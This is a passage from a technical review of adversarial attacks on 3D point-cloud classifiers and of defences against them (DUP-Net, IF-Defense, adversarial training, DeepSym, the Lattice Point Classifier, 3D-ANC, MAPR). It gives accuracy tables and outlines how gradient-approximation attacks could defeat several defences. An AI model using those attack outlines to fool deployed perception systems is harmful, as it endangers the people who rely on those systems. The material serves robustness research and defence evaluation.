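DUP-Net (Denoiser and Upsampler Network) runs SOR first, then passes the remaining points to PU-Net, which turns a sparse cloud into a denser one. PU-Net's training loss has a reconstruction term that keeps the output close to the original surface and a repulsion term that stops the points from bunching together. The version trained on ModelNet40 outputs 2,048 points. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that natural point clouds fill only a small part of the space of all possible clouds. Attacks push a cloud out of that part, and upsampling is meant to bring it back.

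They generated adversarial examples on a bare PointNet and then measured accuracy with each defence in place:

| Attack | No defence | SRS | SOR | PU-Net only | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 86.3% |
| Shifted points | 0.7% | 64.7% | 81.4% | 23.9% | 84.5% |
| Added points (Hausdorff) | 12.7% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 62.7% |
| Three added clusters | 0.7% | 92.0% | – | – | 87.6% |
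| Three added objects | 2.7% | 92.4% | – | – | 68.4% |
| 200 dropped points | 39.1% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 48.1% | 43.7% |

Most of DUP-Net's gain against shifted points comes from SOR. Against dropped points, both filters reduce accuracy because they delete more of a shape that already has holes, and PU-Net does better without them. SRS beats DUP-Net on clusters and small objects, as expected given SOR's weakness with groups of points. SRS's scores there are higher than its clean accuracy, probably because the attacked objects were easier to classify than the full test set.

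Zhou and colleagues considered SOR's lack of a gradient an advantage because it makes better-informed attacks harder, but one of their own experiments gives reason to doubt this. They trained a PointNet with random dropping, at a probability of 0.5, just before max pooling. Unlike SOR, this step lets gradients through, and white-box attacks that shifted or added points reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the differentiable step was a poor imitation of a real filter. A simpler explanation is that random dropping gives little protection once the attacker has gradients.

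### The attack on DUP-Net

Sun and colleagues, who also broke GvG-PointNet++, attacked the publicly released DUP-Net. They treated SOR as a mask and passed the gradient back through PU-Net to the points that SOR kept. They tried to make the classifier output a chosen wrong label while keeping the total movement of the points small. They tested the attack on 250 objects from ten classes, with up to 500 steps for each of ten settings of the distance penalty.

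The table gives the accuracy of PointNet alone, PointNet behind PU-Net, and the full DUP-Net. The first three rows are for this targeted attack, aimed at different parts of the system. The other two are for plain PGD-200, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label.

| Attack | PointNet | PU-Net and PointNet | DUP-Net | Mean total movement (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, on PointNet | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
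| Targeted, on PU-Net and PointNet | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Targeted, on all of DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 7.1% | 5.9% | 5.4% | – |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% | – |

An attacker who accounts for PU-Net but ignores SOR still leaves DUP-Net with 74.7% accuracy. Once the attack includes SOR, accuracy drops to 0.0%.

DUP-Net is 0.8% accurate under PGD at ε = 0.05, slightly worse than PointNet without a defence. Sun and colleagues attribute this to PU-Net's sensitivity to small movements of many points. SOR is also poorly suited to stopping such an attack, because few points stand out as outliers when every point moves by a similar small amount.

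### Does the larger distance count as protection?

The targeted attack needed an average total movement of 1.62 to defeat the full DUP-Net, more than twice the 0.77 it needed against PointNet alone. The defence is arguably useful, because an attacker limited to a total movement of 1.0, for instance, might succeed on far fewer objects than it would against PointNet alone.

However, 1.62 is only what this attack needed. It used approximate gradients, and a better search might find smaller changes. The PGD results suggest that much smaller ones exist. For 1,024 points, a budget of ε = 0.01 limits the total movement to about 0.55, and PGD still reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%. The comparison is not quite fair, because any wrong label counted as a success for PGD while the other attack had to produce a specific one, but most defenders would consider any wrong label a failure.

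The larger changes are still hard to see. Spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates, an L2 distance of 1.62 comes to about 0.03 per coordinate, which is less than ε = 0.05. Sun and colleagues describe the attacked clouds as noisier than those for PU-Net but barely distinguishable by eye. DUP-Net may therefore make a targeted attack harder under an L2 limit, by an unknown amount, but these results show no protection under a limit on each coordinate.

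### JGBA and other ways past the filter

*Efficient Joint Gradient Based Attack Against SOR Defense for 3D Point Cloud* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2020) introduced JGBA, an attack designed to defeat SOR. Its loss covers both the attacked cloud and the points that remain after SOR, and the attack aims to make the classifier mislabel both. To get a gradient for the filtered cloud, Ma and colleagues replaced SOR with a linear approximation, a form of BPDA. The attacker can then use the combined gradients from both clouds to move the points. The finished example should work whether or not the filter is running.

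*Robust Structured Declarative Classifiers for 3D Point Clouds* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested JGBA against DUP-Net with PointNet on ModelNet40. DUP-Net's accuracy was about 70 percentage points below the 89.51% of the paper's own classifier, or roughly 20%. The 89.51% is weak evidence of robustness, because that classifier has no SOR step for JGBA to exploit and relies on gradients that are difficult to compute.

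*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* compared ten attacks against SOR on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. JGBA, which was designed to defeat SOR, succeeded 97.9% of the time on one dataset and 98.1% on the other. All ten attacks succeeded at least 89.2% of the time, so an attacker no longer needs a specialized method.

An attack can also evade the filter by leaving no outliers. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) adds points within 0.025 or 0.05 of the surface, and it outperformed the other attacks in the paper's comparison against SOR. Evading the filter was harder with only a few added points, because the filter's threshold then depends almost entirely on the original cloud and the attacker cannot raise it much.

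Attackers may not need access to the defended system. In *Beyond Defenses* (2026), an ordinarily trained network behind SOR had 67.04% clean accuracy. Adversarial examples made on several substitute networks reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and a 20-step PGD attack with a coordinate budget reduced it to 14.75%.

### IF-Defense: moving points back to a surface

SOR can only delete points, and PU-Net places new ones near those that remain, so neither can restore a missing part. *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) tried to recover the object's whole surface with an implicit function, a network that takes a location in space and a code describing the shape and estimates the probability that the location is inside the object. The surface is where this probability equals a fixed value τ, here 0.2. Because the network learns only from clean objects, it tends to produce plausible shapes even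 from damaged clouds.

One could build a mesh from this surface and sample new points from it. But implicit functions often miss thin parts. In one example, the mesh lost the legs of a chair, and PointNet labelled the result "monitor". Wu and colleagues therefore preferred to move the existing points. The defence first applies SOR and computes the shape code z. It then duplicates or deletes points at random until the cloud has the standard number N, and adjusts their coordinates in 200 optimisation steps to minimise

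$$L = L_G + \lambda L_D, \qquad \lambda = 500$$

The first term, the geometry loss, pulls points towards the surface:

$$L_G = \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{ce}\left(f_\theta(z, x_i),\, \tau\right)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the implicit function and $L_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy between its output and τ, which is smallest when the two are equal. A point outside the object with a predicted probability of 0.05 has a loss of 0.64, and a point inside with a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.84. Moving either point to the surface reduces its loss to 0.50.

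If the network misses a chair leg, the predicted probability around the leg is almost constant. The geometry loss then has almost no gradient there, so the points on the leg stay where they are.

The second term, the distribution loss, spreads the points out:

$$L_D = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{x_j \in \mathrm{knn}(x_i,\,k)} -\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert \, e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / h^2}$$

With k = 5 and h = 0.03, the loss for a single pair is lowest when the points are h/√2, or about 0.021, apart. Points closer than this push each other away, and points much further apart have almost no effect on each other. This repulsion undoes attacks that slide points along the surface and change only their density.

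Wu and colleagues tested the defence with PointNet on ModelNet40 against a wider range of attacks. The kNN attack keeps points close to their neighbours, so it mostly moves them along the surface. LG-GAN deforms the whole shape with a trained generator. AdvPC makes its examples transfer better by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the cloud.

| Attack | No defence | SOR | DUP-Net | IF-Defense |
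|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.41% | 87.88% | 87.76% | 87.64% |
| Shifted points | 0.00% | 82.81% | 84.56% | 86.30% |
| Added points (Chamfer) | 0.00% | 82.58% | 83.63% | 86.83% |
| kNN | 8.51% | 76.63% | 80.31% | 86.95% |
| 200 dropped points | 40.24% | 42.59% | 46.92% | 64.63% |
| LG-GAN | 4.40% | 34.90% | 35.81% | 48.11% |
| AdvPC | 0.00% | 75.45% | 77.55% | 80.72% |

IF-Defense improves most on SOR and DUP-Net when the attack removes or deforms parts of the object. The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. In the same experiments, adversarial training reached only 25.37% accuracy against shifted points, but there the attacker had full access to the defended network. Because of this difference, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, the results do not show which defence is stronger.

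IF-Defense also depends heavily on SOR when an attacker adds points. Without SOR, its accuracy falls from 86.83% to 63.12% with PointNet and from 84.20% to 48.58% with DGCNN. This is likely because a stray point far from the object, like a point on a missed chair leg, gets almost no gradient from the geometry loss, so it stays where it is.

### Has IF-Defense faced a fully adaptive attack?

Wu and colleagues designed an attack that assumes full knowledge of the defence. They considered it impossible to backpropagate the classifier's loss through SOR and the optimisation, so they attacked the implicit function instead. One term of their loss makes the attacked cloud's shape code as different as possible from the original, and the other moves the points away from the original surface. Under this attack, IF-Defense kept 65.90% accuracy with PointNet, 63.80% with PointNet++ and 61.81% with DGCNN.

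They presented this as a study of the worst case, but the loss does not include the classifier, which makes it inconsistent in the terms of Tramèr and colleagues. The network may still classify a badly distorted chair as a chair, while a much smaller change in the right place could alter the label.

Accuracy was much lower under JGBA. Li and colleagues found that IF-Defense with PointNet scored roughly 20%, similar to DUP-Net and about 70 percentage points below their own classifier. JGBA approximates SOR but ignores the restoration that follows, so this test was also only partly adaptive. The worst-case accuracy under the same attack limits can be no higher than this figure, and may be lower.

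A fully adaptive attack could apply BPDA to the whole defence. Every restored point starts as an input point, so the identity function is a natural approximation of the restoration. Wu and colleagues measured about one second per restoration on one graphics card, so a 200-step attack would take a few minutes per object, which is slow but feasible.

### What filters are still good for, and what they cost

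SOR is still useful for its original purpose of removing stray points from scans. It also stops attackers who add isolated points without accounting for the filter. SRS works better against compact clusters, and random subsampling is the basis of provable defences.

IF-Defense can help when a scan contains too few points. Wu and colleagues randomly deleted 800 of the 1,024 points in each cloud. DGCNN's accuracy fell to 16.57% without a defence and to 12.97% with SOR, but was 81.12% with IF-Defense. PointNet gained much less, rising from 79.38% to 82.37%, because it processes each point alone and depends less on point density.

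The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the network. The next table gives Wu and colleagues' results on unattacked ModelNet40 objects. It includes two further networks, PointConv and RS-CNN, which apply convolutions to neighbouring points.

| Network | No defence | SRS | SOR | DUP-Net | IF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.41% | 87.44% | 87.88% | 87.76% | 87.64% |
| PointNet++ | 89.34% | 83.59% | 86.95% | 85.78% | 89.02% |
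| DGCNN | 91.49% | 81.32% | 88.61% | 53.54% | 89.22% |
| PointConv | 88.49% | 85.23% | 87.28% | 78.73% | 88.21% |
| RS-CNN | 92.02% | 91.15% | 90.98% | 90.23% | 91.26% |

DUP-Net lowers PointNet's accuracy by less than one percentage point and DGCNN's by nearly 38. DGCNN builds its features from each point's nearest neighbours, and upsampling packs the points much more densely than in DGCNN's training data. Zhou and colleagues had already seen this effect when they gave DGCNN clouds that they had shifted to fool PointNet. DGCNN classified 91.2% of them correctly without a defence and 40.7% with DUP-Net.

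The losses for IF-Defense are small partly because Wu and colleagues trained the classifiers on both clean and restored clouds. They did this because networks trained only on clean clouds lost up to 5% accuracy on unattacked objects. A defender who puts IF-Defense in front of an existing classifier without retraining it should therefore expect a larger loss than the table shows.

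## Training on adversarial examples, and which parts of the network matter

Unlike filtering, adversarial training changes the classifier itself by training it on attacked clouds with their correct labels. The attacks are generated using the network's current weights, so they change as the network improves. Adversarial training adds no cleaning step before the network, so an attacker can run PGD on it directly, which also makes its robustness easier to test.

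### The min-max problem and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst permitted attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here x is a training cloud, y is its label, and δ is a movement of its points, chosen from the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. The expectation averages over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's.

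Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so trainers approximate it with a short PGD attack. In their 2020 work on adaptive attacks, Sun and colleagues used PGD-7 with ε = 0.05. One training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of clouds and move each one to a random position within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps of 0.05/7, or about 0.007, to raise the loss.
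3. Compute the loss on the attacked clouds and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.

Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. The attack may also miss the most damaging value, because its seven steps move a coordinate by at most 0.05 in total, half the width of the permitted interval. For example, if the random start moves a coordinate from 0.300 to 0.260 and the most damaging value is 0.350, the attack stops at 0.310. The network then learns to resist a weaker attack than the one it will face.

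### Why maximum pooling gets in the way

Sun and colleagues found that the pooling step largely determines how well adversarial training works. During training, the gradient passes back through this step to the individual points. The table shows how much of the gradient reaches each of five points for a single feature. The last column uses made-up weights that depend on a point's rank.

| Point | Feature value | Maximum | Sum | Median | Weights by rank |
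|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Pooled value | – | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.635 |

With maximum pooling, only point A affects what the network learns about this feature, so in a cloud of 1,024 points, the other 1,023 contribute nothing. Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results of adversarial training with maximum pooling to this loss of information and the lack of smoothness.

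The loss of information can't be the whole explanation, because PointNet learns well in ordinary training with the same single-point gradient. The lack of smoothness probably matters more under attack, because the attack keeps moving points and a small movement can make a different point the maximum. The weights the network adjusts for one attacked cloud may therefore depend on quite different points in the next.

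### Sum, median and attention

Sum pooling sends an equal gradient to every point, which makes training smoother. But it also gives every point equal weight in the result, including those the attacker has altered, so the network can't emphasise the informative points and is less accurate on clean clouds.

Median pooling was the worst of the three as a defence, even though a few extreme values barely shift a median. PGD needs many more steps to raise the loss of a median-pooled network, so a seven-step attack in training produces weak examples. An attacker who runs more steps can still find strong ones. For most of the pooling methods, accuracy settled after about 200 attack steps, but with the median it was still falling after 1,000.

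Attention-based pooling computes a weight for each point and takes the weighted sum of the features. In the simplest version, called ATT, the pooled vector is

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i f_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V f_i)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V f_j)\right)}$$

where $f_i$ holds the features of point i, and the network learns w and V. The weight $a_i$ applies to all of a point's features at once. A point on a chair leg may be very informative for one feature and useless for another, but attention has to treat both the same way. Sun and colleagues use this to explain why the three attention methods they tried performed much like sum pooling.

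### Sorting, and DeepSym

Sorting-based pooling gets around this limit. It sorts the values of each feature separately, from largest to smallest, and then applies learned weights to the ranks. In FSPool, one such method, the pooled value of feature j is

$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{i,j}\, \tilde{F}_{i,j}$$

where $\tilde{F}_{i,j}$ is the i-th largest value of feature j. The order of the points in the file makes no difference, because the weights belong to ranks. Maximum, sum and median pooling are all special cases with fixed weights.

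Sorting the values of one feature avoids the instability that Qi and colleagues encountered when they sorted whole points. Two values are equal when they swap ranks, so the sorted list changes continuously as the values change.

DeepSym, the pooling method that Sun and colleagues proposed, makes two changes to FSPool. The features normally come out of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves many tied values, which Sun and colleagues thought would make the sorting unstable, so DeepSym first passes the features through another linear layer. After sorting, it replaces FSPool's single weighted sum with a small neural network:

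$$g_j = \mathrm{MLP}\left(\tilde{F}'_{:,j}\right)$$

This network has five layers, with 512, 128, 32, 8 and 1 units, and processes the full sorted list for one feature. All features share its weights, so the method can handle 1,024 features without becoming too large. SoftPool, another sorting method, has to cut the number of features to eight.

The next table gives clean accuracy on ModelNet40 after PGD-7 training, followed by accuracy under PGD-200. Both PGD-7 and PGD-200 use ε = 0.05. DeepSets and DSS resemble PointNet, but their layers also mix in a pooled summary of the whole cloud. PMA and ATT-GATE are the other two attention methods.

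| Pooling | PointNet | DeepSets | DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% / 16.1% | 71.1% / 21.8% | 78.8% / 21.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% / 25.1% | 54.1% / 24.8% | 73.3% / 25.3% |
| Median | 84.6% / 7.5% | 72.7% / 11.0% | 82.4% / 9.3% |
| ATT | 73.5% / 22.1% | 52.3% / 23.2% | 72.8% / 23.9% |
| ATT-GATE | 75.1% / 23.2% | 63.9% / 24.8% | 73.3% / 26.1% |
| PMA | 73.9% / 25.4% | 51.9% / 20.9% | 72.5% / 23.9% |
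| FSPool | 82.8% / 29.8% | 73.8% / 25.3% | 81.5% / 26.1% |
| SoftPool | 79.8% / 30.1% | 72.1% / 24.9% | 80.2% / 26.5% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% / 33.6% | 74.2% / 26.9% | 81.6% / 31.4% |

DeepSym more than doubles PointNet's robust accuracy, from 16.1% to 33.6%, and slightly raises its clean accuracy. Its gain in robust accuracy over sum pooling is smaller, at 8.5 percentage points on PointNet, 6.1 on DSS and only 2.1 on DeepSets. Its advantage over sum pooling is clearer in clean accuracy, at 6 to 20 points.

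Training on a stronger attack, PGD-20, helped further, perhaps partly because twenty steps of 0.005 are enough to cross the whole permitted interval. PointNet reached 47.0% with DeepSym, 40.5% with SoftPool and 18.5% with maximum pooling. Maximum pooling gained only 2.4 points from the extra steps, so the benefit depended on the pooling operation. In a separate PGD-7 experiment, Sun and colleagues removed the random rotations that PointNet's training code applies to each object. This made the task easier and raised baseline accuracy, and DeepSym kept its lead.

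DeepSym is not expensive at test time. It raised PointNet's prediction time from 2.2 to 3.1 milliseconds, although memory use roughly doubled.

These networks have no hidden filter or random step, so PGD on the full network is a reasonable white-box test, but it is only one attack, and results also depend on an attack's settings. BIM, another attack, also ran for 200 steps at ε = 0.05 and left PointNet with DeepSym at 52.5% accuracy, higher than its accuracy under PGD-200 after either PGD-7 or PGD-20 training. BIM starts at the original cloud and takes steps of only 0.00025, so it can barely reach the edge of the budget by its last step. The 47.0% is best read as an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

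### The obfuscation objection

The most serious objection to adversarial training in this field comes from Jiachen Sun, who also led the DeepSym work. In 2023, Sun and colleagues argued that adversarial training of point-cloud models suffers from gradient obfuscation, which leaves the models vulnerable to powerful attacks. *PointDP* (2022), which describes the same group's purification method, states that standard adversarial training is a poor defence against strong black-box attacks.

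Adversarial training adds nothing that blocks gradients, but many point-cloud networks already contain a step that does. Sun and colleagues left PointNet++ and DGCNN out of their 2020 experiments because both networks select groups of neighbouring points, and they wrote that such non-differentiable steps make adversarial training ineffective.

Suppose the 20th-nearest neighbour of a point in DGCNN is 0.100 away and the 21st is 0.102 away. If the attacker pushes the 20th neighbour outwards by 0.003, the 21st replaces it on the list, and the edge features can change abruptly. The gradient is computed with the list of neighbours held fixed, so it doesn't reflect the swap. PGD will therefore usually miss adversarial examples that depend on such swaps. Training with PGD doesn't teach the network to resist them, and testing with PGD doesn't reveal the weakness. A black-box attack can still find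 them because it only compares outputs before and after a change.

If this explanation is right, it should apply to DGCNN, PointNet++ and PCT, which groups neighbouring points before its attention layers, but not to PointNet, which passes each point through the perceptron separately. White-box results for adversarially trained DGCNN and PCT are therefore more suspect than the DeepSym results. PointNet with DeepSym kept 72.1% to 73.1% accuracy under the three black-box attacks in the 2020 paper, well above its accuracy under the iterative white-box attacks, but the black-box attacks' small query limit again makes this weak evidence against obfuscation.

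Besides the problem of obfuscation, a network trained on one attack may do poorly against another. In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ordinary classifiers on a mixture of clean clouds and examples from IFGM, an iterative gradient attack. For PointNet, this raised accuracy under IFGM from 1.6% to 15.1% but lowered it under AdvPC from 17.6% to 4.9%. Average accuracy over five attacks fell from 39.5% with no defence to 25.3%. The fine-tuned network was a baseline in a paper promoting another defence, and more careful training might well give better results. But the blocked gradients in DGCNN can't explain PointNet's failure, because PointNet has no neighbour search.

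### The Lattice Point Classifier

Li and colleagues, who ran the JGBA tests on DUP-Net and IF-Defense, built a classifier whose gradient is deliberately hard to compute. Their Lattice Point Classifier converts the point cloud into a flat image, then classifies it with an ordinary image network.

The first step multiplies each point by a fixed matrix:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

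This projects the cloud onto a plane. The point (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) becomes (0.3, −0.3, 0.0). If an attacker adds 0.05 to all three coordinates, the result doesn't change, because each row of the matrix sums to zero. Movement in that direction has no effect, but the projection also removes the object's depth in that direction.

A lattice divides the plane into triangles. The classifier describes a projected point P by its position relative to the corners A, B and C of its triangle:

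$$P = \alpha A + \beta B + \gamma C, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

In the version that worked best on ModelNet40, the classifier then replaces every positive weight with 1. All points inside a triangle now look the same, and averaging over the cloud gives an image of which corners have points nearby. A movement changes the image only if it carries a point into another triangle. For equal-sided triangles with side l, a point has to move more than

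$$\frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\, l \cdot \min(\alpha, \beta, \gamma)$$

across the plane. From the centre of a triangle that is about 0.29 l, but from a spot close to an edge it is almost nothing. Larger triangles tolerate more movement and blur more of the shape.

Li and colleagues present the projection as an optimisation problem in which the classifier looks for the combination of lattice corners that best reproduces each point. The gradient of the solution is implicit, so an attacker has to obtain it by differentiating the conditions for an optimum. This gives a system of linear equations that may have no unique solution or may contain derivatives that can't be computed. An attacker who tries to solve the system anyway gets misleading directions. Li and colleagues distinguish this from gradient obfuscation, which they associate with steps that break the gradient altogether.

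The distinction matters little to an attacker. In both cases the adversarial examples may exist while the gradient fails to lead to them, and the results on ModelNet40 look very much like that:

| Attack | PointNet | DUP-Net | IF-Defense | Lattice Point Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.15% | 89.30% | 87.60% | 89.51% |
| FGSM (one step) | 45.99% | 61.63% | 38.75% | 89.51% |
| JGBA (40 steps) | 0.00% | 1.14% | 5.37% | 89.51% |

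(The abstract's gap of about 70 percentage points is close to the ScanNet result. On ModelNet40, JGBA left DUP-Net and IF-Defense with far less than the 20% that this gap would imply.)

The Lattice Point Classifier's accuracy is the same to two decimal places with and without an attack, and the attacks' success rate is exactly zero. Versions with two other image networks show the same pattern. An attack with a budget of 0.1 should change at least a few labels among 2,468 objects by chance alone. The attacks most likely had no usable gradient. Replacing every positive weight with 1 makes the image constant inside each triangle, so its true gradient there is zero, as in a defence that rounds coordinates.

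Li and colleagues also ran targeted attacks with ten random restarts of 500 steps each, and most of the successful ones found their best example in the first few steps. They took this as further support for implicit gradients, since random search contributed more than the gradient, but on Athalye and colleagues' list it is closer to a warning sign.

An attack that rotates the object without using gradients succeeded 99.54% of the time, about as often as against plain PointNet. When Li and colleagues trained the classifier on randomly rotated objects, the success rate fell to 67.33%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 89.5% to 84.8%. The attack's success shows that the classifier is far from robust in general, but it doesn't prove that small adversarial movements exist, because rotation can move points much further than a budget of 0.1 allows.

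The test was not adaptive, since JGBA was built for a different defence and Li and colleagues report no attack designed for the lattice. An attacker could use BPDA, running the real classifier on the forward pass and using the original weights α, β and γ on the backward pass. These weights should be a good approximation, because they vary smoothly within a triangle and a classifier trained on them was nearly as accurate on clean clouds (88.2% against 88.9% with the same image network). Until someone tries this attack, the 89.51% is weak evidence of worst-case accuracy.

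### 3D-ANC: spreading the classes apart

Two more recent methods change the training without using adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues observed that point-cloud networks give similar features to objects from different classes, so an attacker doesn't have to move an object's features far to change its predicted label. Their method, 3D-ANC, forces the features of different classes apart.

It borrows from neural collapse, a pattern that researchers have observed in image classifiers after long training on balanced data. The features of all objects in a class shrink towards a single vector, and the vectors for the different classes spread out as evenly as possible. In this arrangement, called a simplex equiangular tight frame, any two of K class vectors of length 1 satisfy

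$$m_i^\top m_j = -\frac{1}{K-1} \qquad (i \neq j)$$

The class vectors are 120° apart with three classes and about 91.5° apart with the 40 classes of ModelNet40, so any two of the 40 are nearly perpendicular.

3D-ANC builds this arrangement into the last layer from the start and trains the rest of the network to produce features that line up with it. Two additions deal with the peculiarities of point-cloud data. ModelNet40 has about 900 chairs and fewer than a tenth as many bowls, so the network may rotate the whole frame during training to fit the data better, without changing the angles. Some classes also have nearly the same shape, such as desk and table. For these, Huang and colleagues add a feature direction loss:

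$$L_{FDL} = -\cos(h, \bar{h}_k) + \cos(h, \bar{h}_{k'})$$

Here $h$ is the object's feature vector, $\bar{h}_k$ is the mean for its own class, and $\bar{h}_{k'}$ is the mean for the nearest other class. The loss is low when $h$ is close to $\bar{h}_k$ and far from $\bar{h}_{k'}$.

The table gives the results on ModelNet40. The average covers IFGM, AdvPC and three attacks that shift, add or drop points. The shape-invariant attack limits the directions in which points can move, to keep the surface intact.

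| Network | Clean: ordinary / 3D-ANC | Average of five attacks: ordinary / 3D-ANC | Shape-invariant attack: ordinary / 3D-ANC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 86.2% / 87.1% | 39.5% / 78.8% | 18.7% / 53.0% |
| DGCNN | 88.9% / 90.9% | 27.2% / 80.9% | 2.5% / 28.4% |
| PCT | 89.6% / 91.0% | 47.5% / 77.3% | 3.6% / 24.6% |

Huang and colleagues highlight that DGCNN's accuracy rises from 27.2% to 80.9%. But its accuracy is only 28.4% under the shape-invariant attack, so it can be no higher against an attacker who can choose any of these attacks.

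The five attacks also seem weak. Xiang and colleagues' original version of the shifting attack succeeded against PointNet every time, even though it had to produce a specific wrong label. In this test any wrong label counted, yet the undefended PointNet kept 64.4% accuracy. These averages are not comparable with results under PGD-200, which leaves ordinary networks at or near zero accuracy.

Most of the improvement comes from the fixed frame. On PointNet, it accounts for 38.1 points of the 39.3-point average gain, and it raises accuracy under IFGM from 1.6% to 78.5% without adversarial examples in training. Well-separated classes could plausibly explain a gain that large, but a new last layer and loss can also leave the attacker with a poor gradient, and Huang and colleagues didn't run a test that would distinguish these explanations.

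Huang and colleagues report no adaptive attack. A first attempt could increase their own feature direction loss, which would push the object's features away from its class and towards the nearest other one. The attack would also have to handle statistical outlier removal, which 3D-ANC applies before classification. They don't say whether their attacks accounted for this filter.

### Manifold-aligned regularization

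*Beyond Defenses* attributes the weakness to a mismatch between an object's surface and the features that the network computes from it. A change that barely alters the surface can cause a large change in the features. The paper proposes Manifold-Aligned Point Recognition (MAPR), which penalises this mismatch during training.

MAPR first gives the network 17 extra numbers for each point. One estimates curvature by measuring how far the point lies from the weighted average of its 20 nearest neighbours. The others come from repeating this averaging one, two, four and eight times, which describes the shape at increasingly coarse scales. Four of the 17 are meant to describe the density of points, but they give the network no information. As defined, they always equal 1 because the weights in each average add up to 1.

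For each training cloud X, MAPR then makes a second version X′ by rotating it slightly and adding random noise. It compares the network's predictions for the two versions, p and q, and adds this term to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{cons} = \frac{D(p, q)}{\lVert \Phi(X) - \Phi(X') \rVert^2 + c}$$

D measures how much the predicted probabilities differ, Φ stands for the 17 extra features, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the predictions differ by 0.2 and the squared difference between the features is 0.1, the penalty is about 2. If the squared difference is 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.4, because a real change in shape may justify a change in the prediction.

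Making the random versions of each cloud takes little computation. Training takes 2 to 2.5 times as long as usual and about half as long as adversarial training in the same experiments.

Each cell of the next table lists a network's accuracy on ModelNet40 after ordinary training, adversarial training and MAPR, in that order. Of the five networks, CurveNet and PointMLP are newer classifiers. The white-box attack is PGD with 20 steps and a limit on how far each coordinate can move. The transfer attack uses adversarial examples generated on several substitute networks.

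| Network | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 11.35% / 21.56% / 32.82% | 2.35% / 7.50% / 23.10% |
| PointNet++ | 11.55% / 19.49% / 61.79% | 9.28% / 11.87% / 47.53% |
| DGCNN | 7.50% / 42.63% / 50.20% | 39.22% / 50.89% / 47.16% |
| CurveNet | 63.90% / 75.61% / 69.45% | 60.78% / 66.49% / 66.00% |
| PointMLP | 10.78% / 32.78% / 55.83% | 21.60% / 36.95% / 50.89% |

MAPR beats ordinary training throughout, with an average gain of 20.02 percentage points across eight attacks. It also beats adversarial training under the white-box attack on every network except CurveNet. However, that comparison favours MAPR, because the adversarial training used an L2 limit of 0.05, while the white-box test limits each coordinate. If the 0.05 refers to total movement, as an L2 limit normally does, spreading it evenly over 2,048 points moves each coordinate by only about 0.0006, and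 training on such small movements would be poor preparation for this test.

The transfer results are more worrying because, with MAPR, the transfer attack is stronger than the white-box attack on all five networks, which is a sign of gradient obfuscation. After ordinary or adversarial training, the white-box attack was still stronger on DGCNN and PointMLP. MAPR's extra features depend on which points are neighbours, which may make the gradients less useful to PGD. But the transfer attack was also stronger on three of the networks after ordinary training, so part of the effect could have a simpler cause. 20 steps may be too few, and the two attacks may have different limits.

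The PointNet++ results are another reason for caution. Under the white-box attack, its accuracy was 8.59% with the extra features alone and 11.47% with the consistency penalty alone, no better than with ordinary training. With both, it was 61.79%. The two parts may work only in combination, but a jump this large should be tested with an attack designed against both, and *Beyond Defenses* reports no adaptive attack.

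The benefit also shrinks on real scans. On ScanObjectNN, white-box accuracy with MAPR was 26.34% for CurveNet, 16.10% for PointNet++ and between 6% and 8% for the other three networks.

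## Self-supervised pretraining before adversarial training

Adversarial training usually starts from random weights, so the network has to learn what objects look like while it learns to resist attacks. With pretraining, the network first learns about shapes from a task that needs no labels, and adversarial training then starts from those weights. Sun and colleagues (2021) found that pretraining raised PointNet's accuracy under PGD-200 by 14 percentage points on ModelNet40. DGCNN and PCT gained less, and a later test of such networks casts doubt on the figures for both.

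### Three tasks that need no labels

In self-supervised learning, the trainer alters or compresses an object and the network learns to recover what was lost. The original object supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. (Self-training at test time, the subject of *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024), is a different idea, in which a network keeps learning from its own predictions.)

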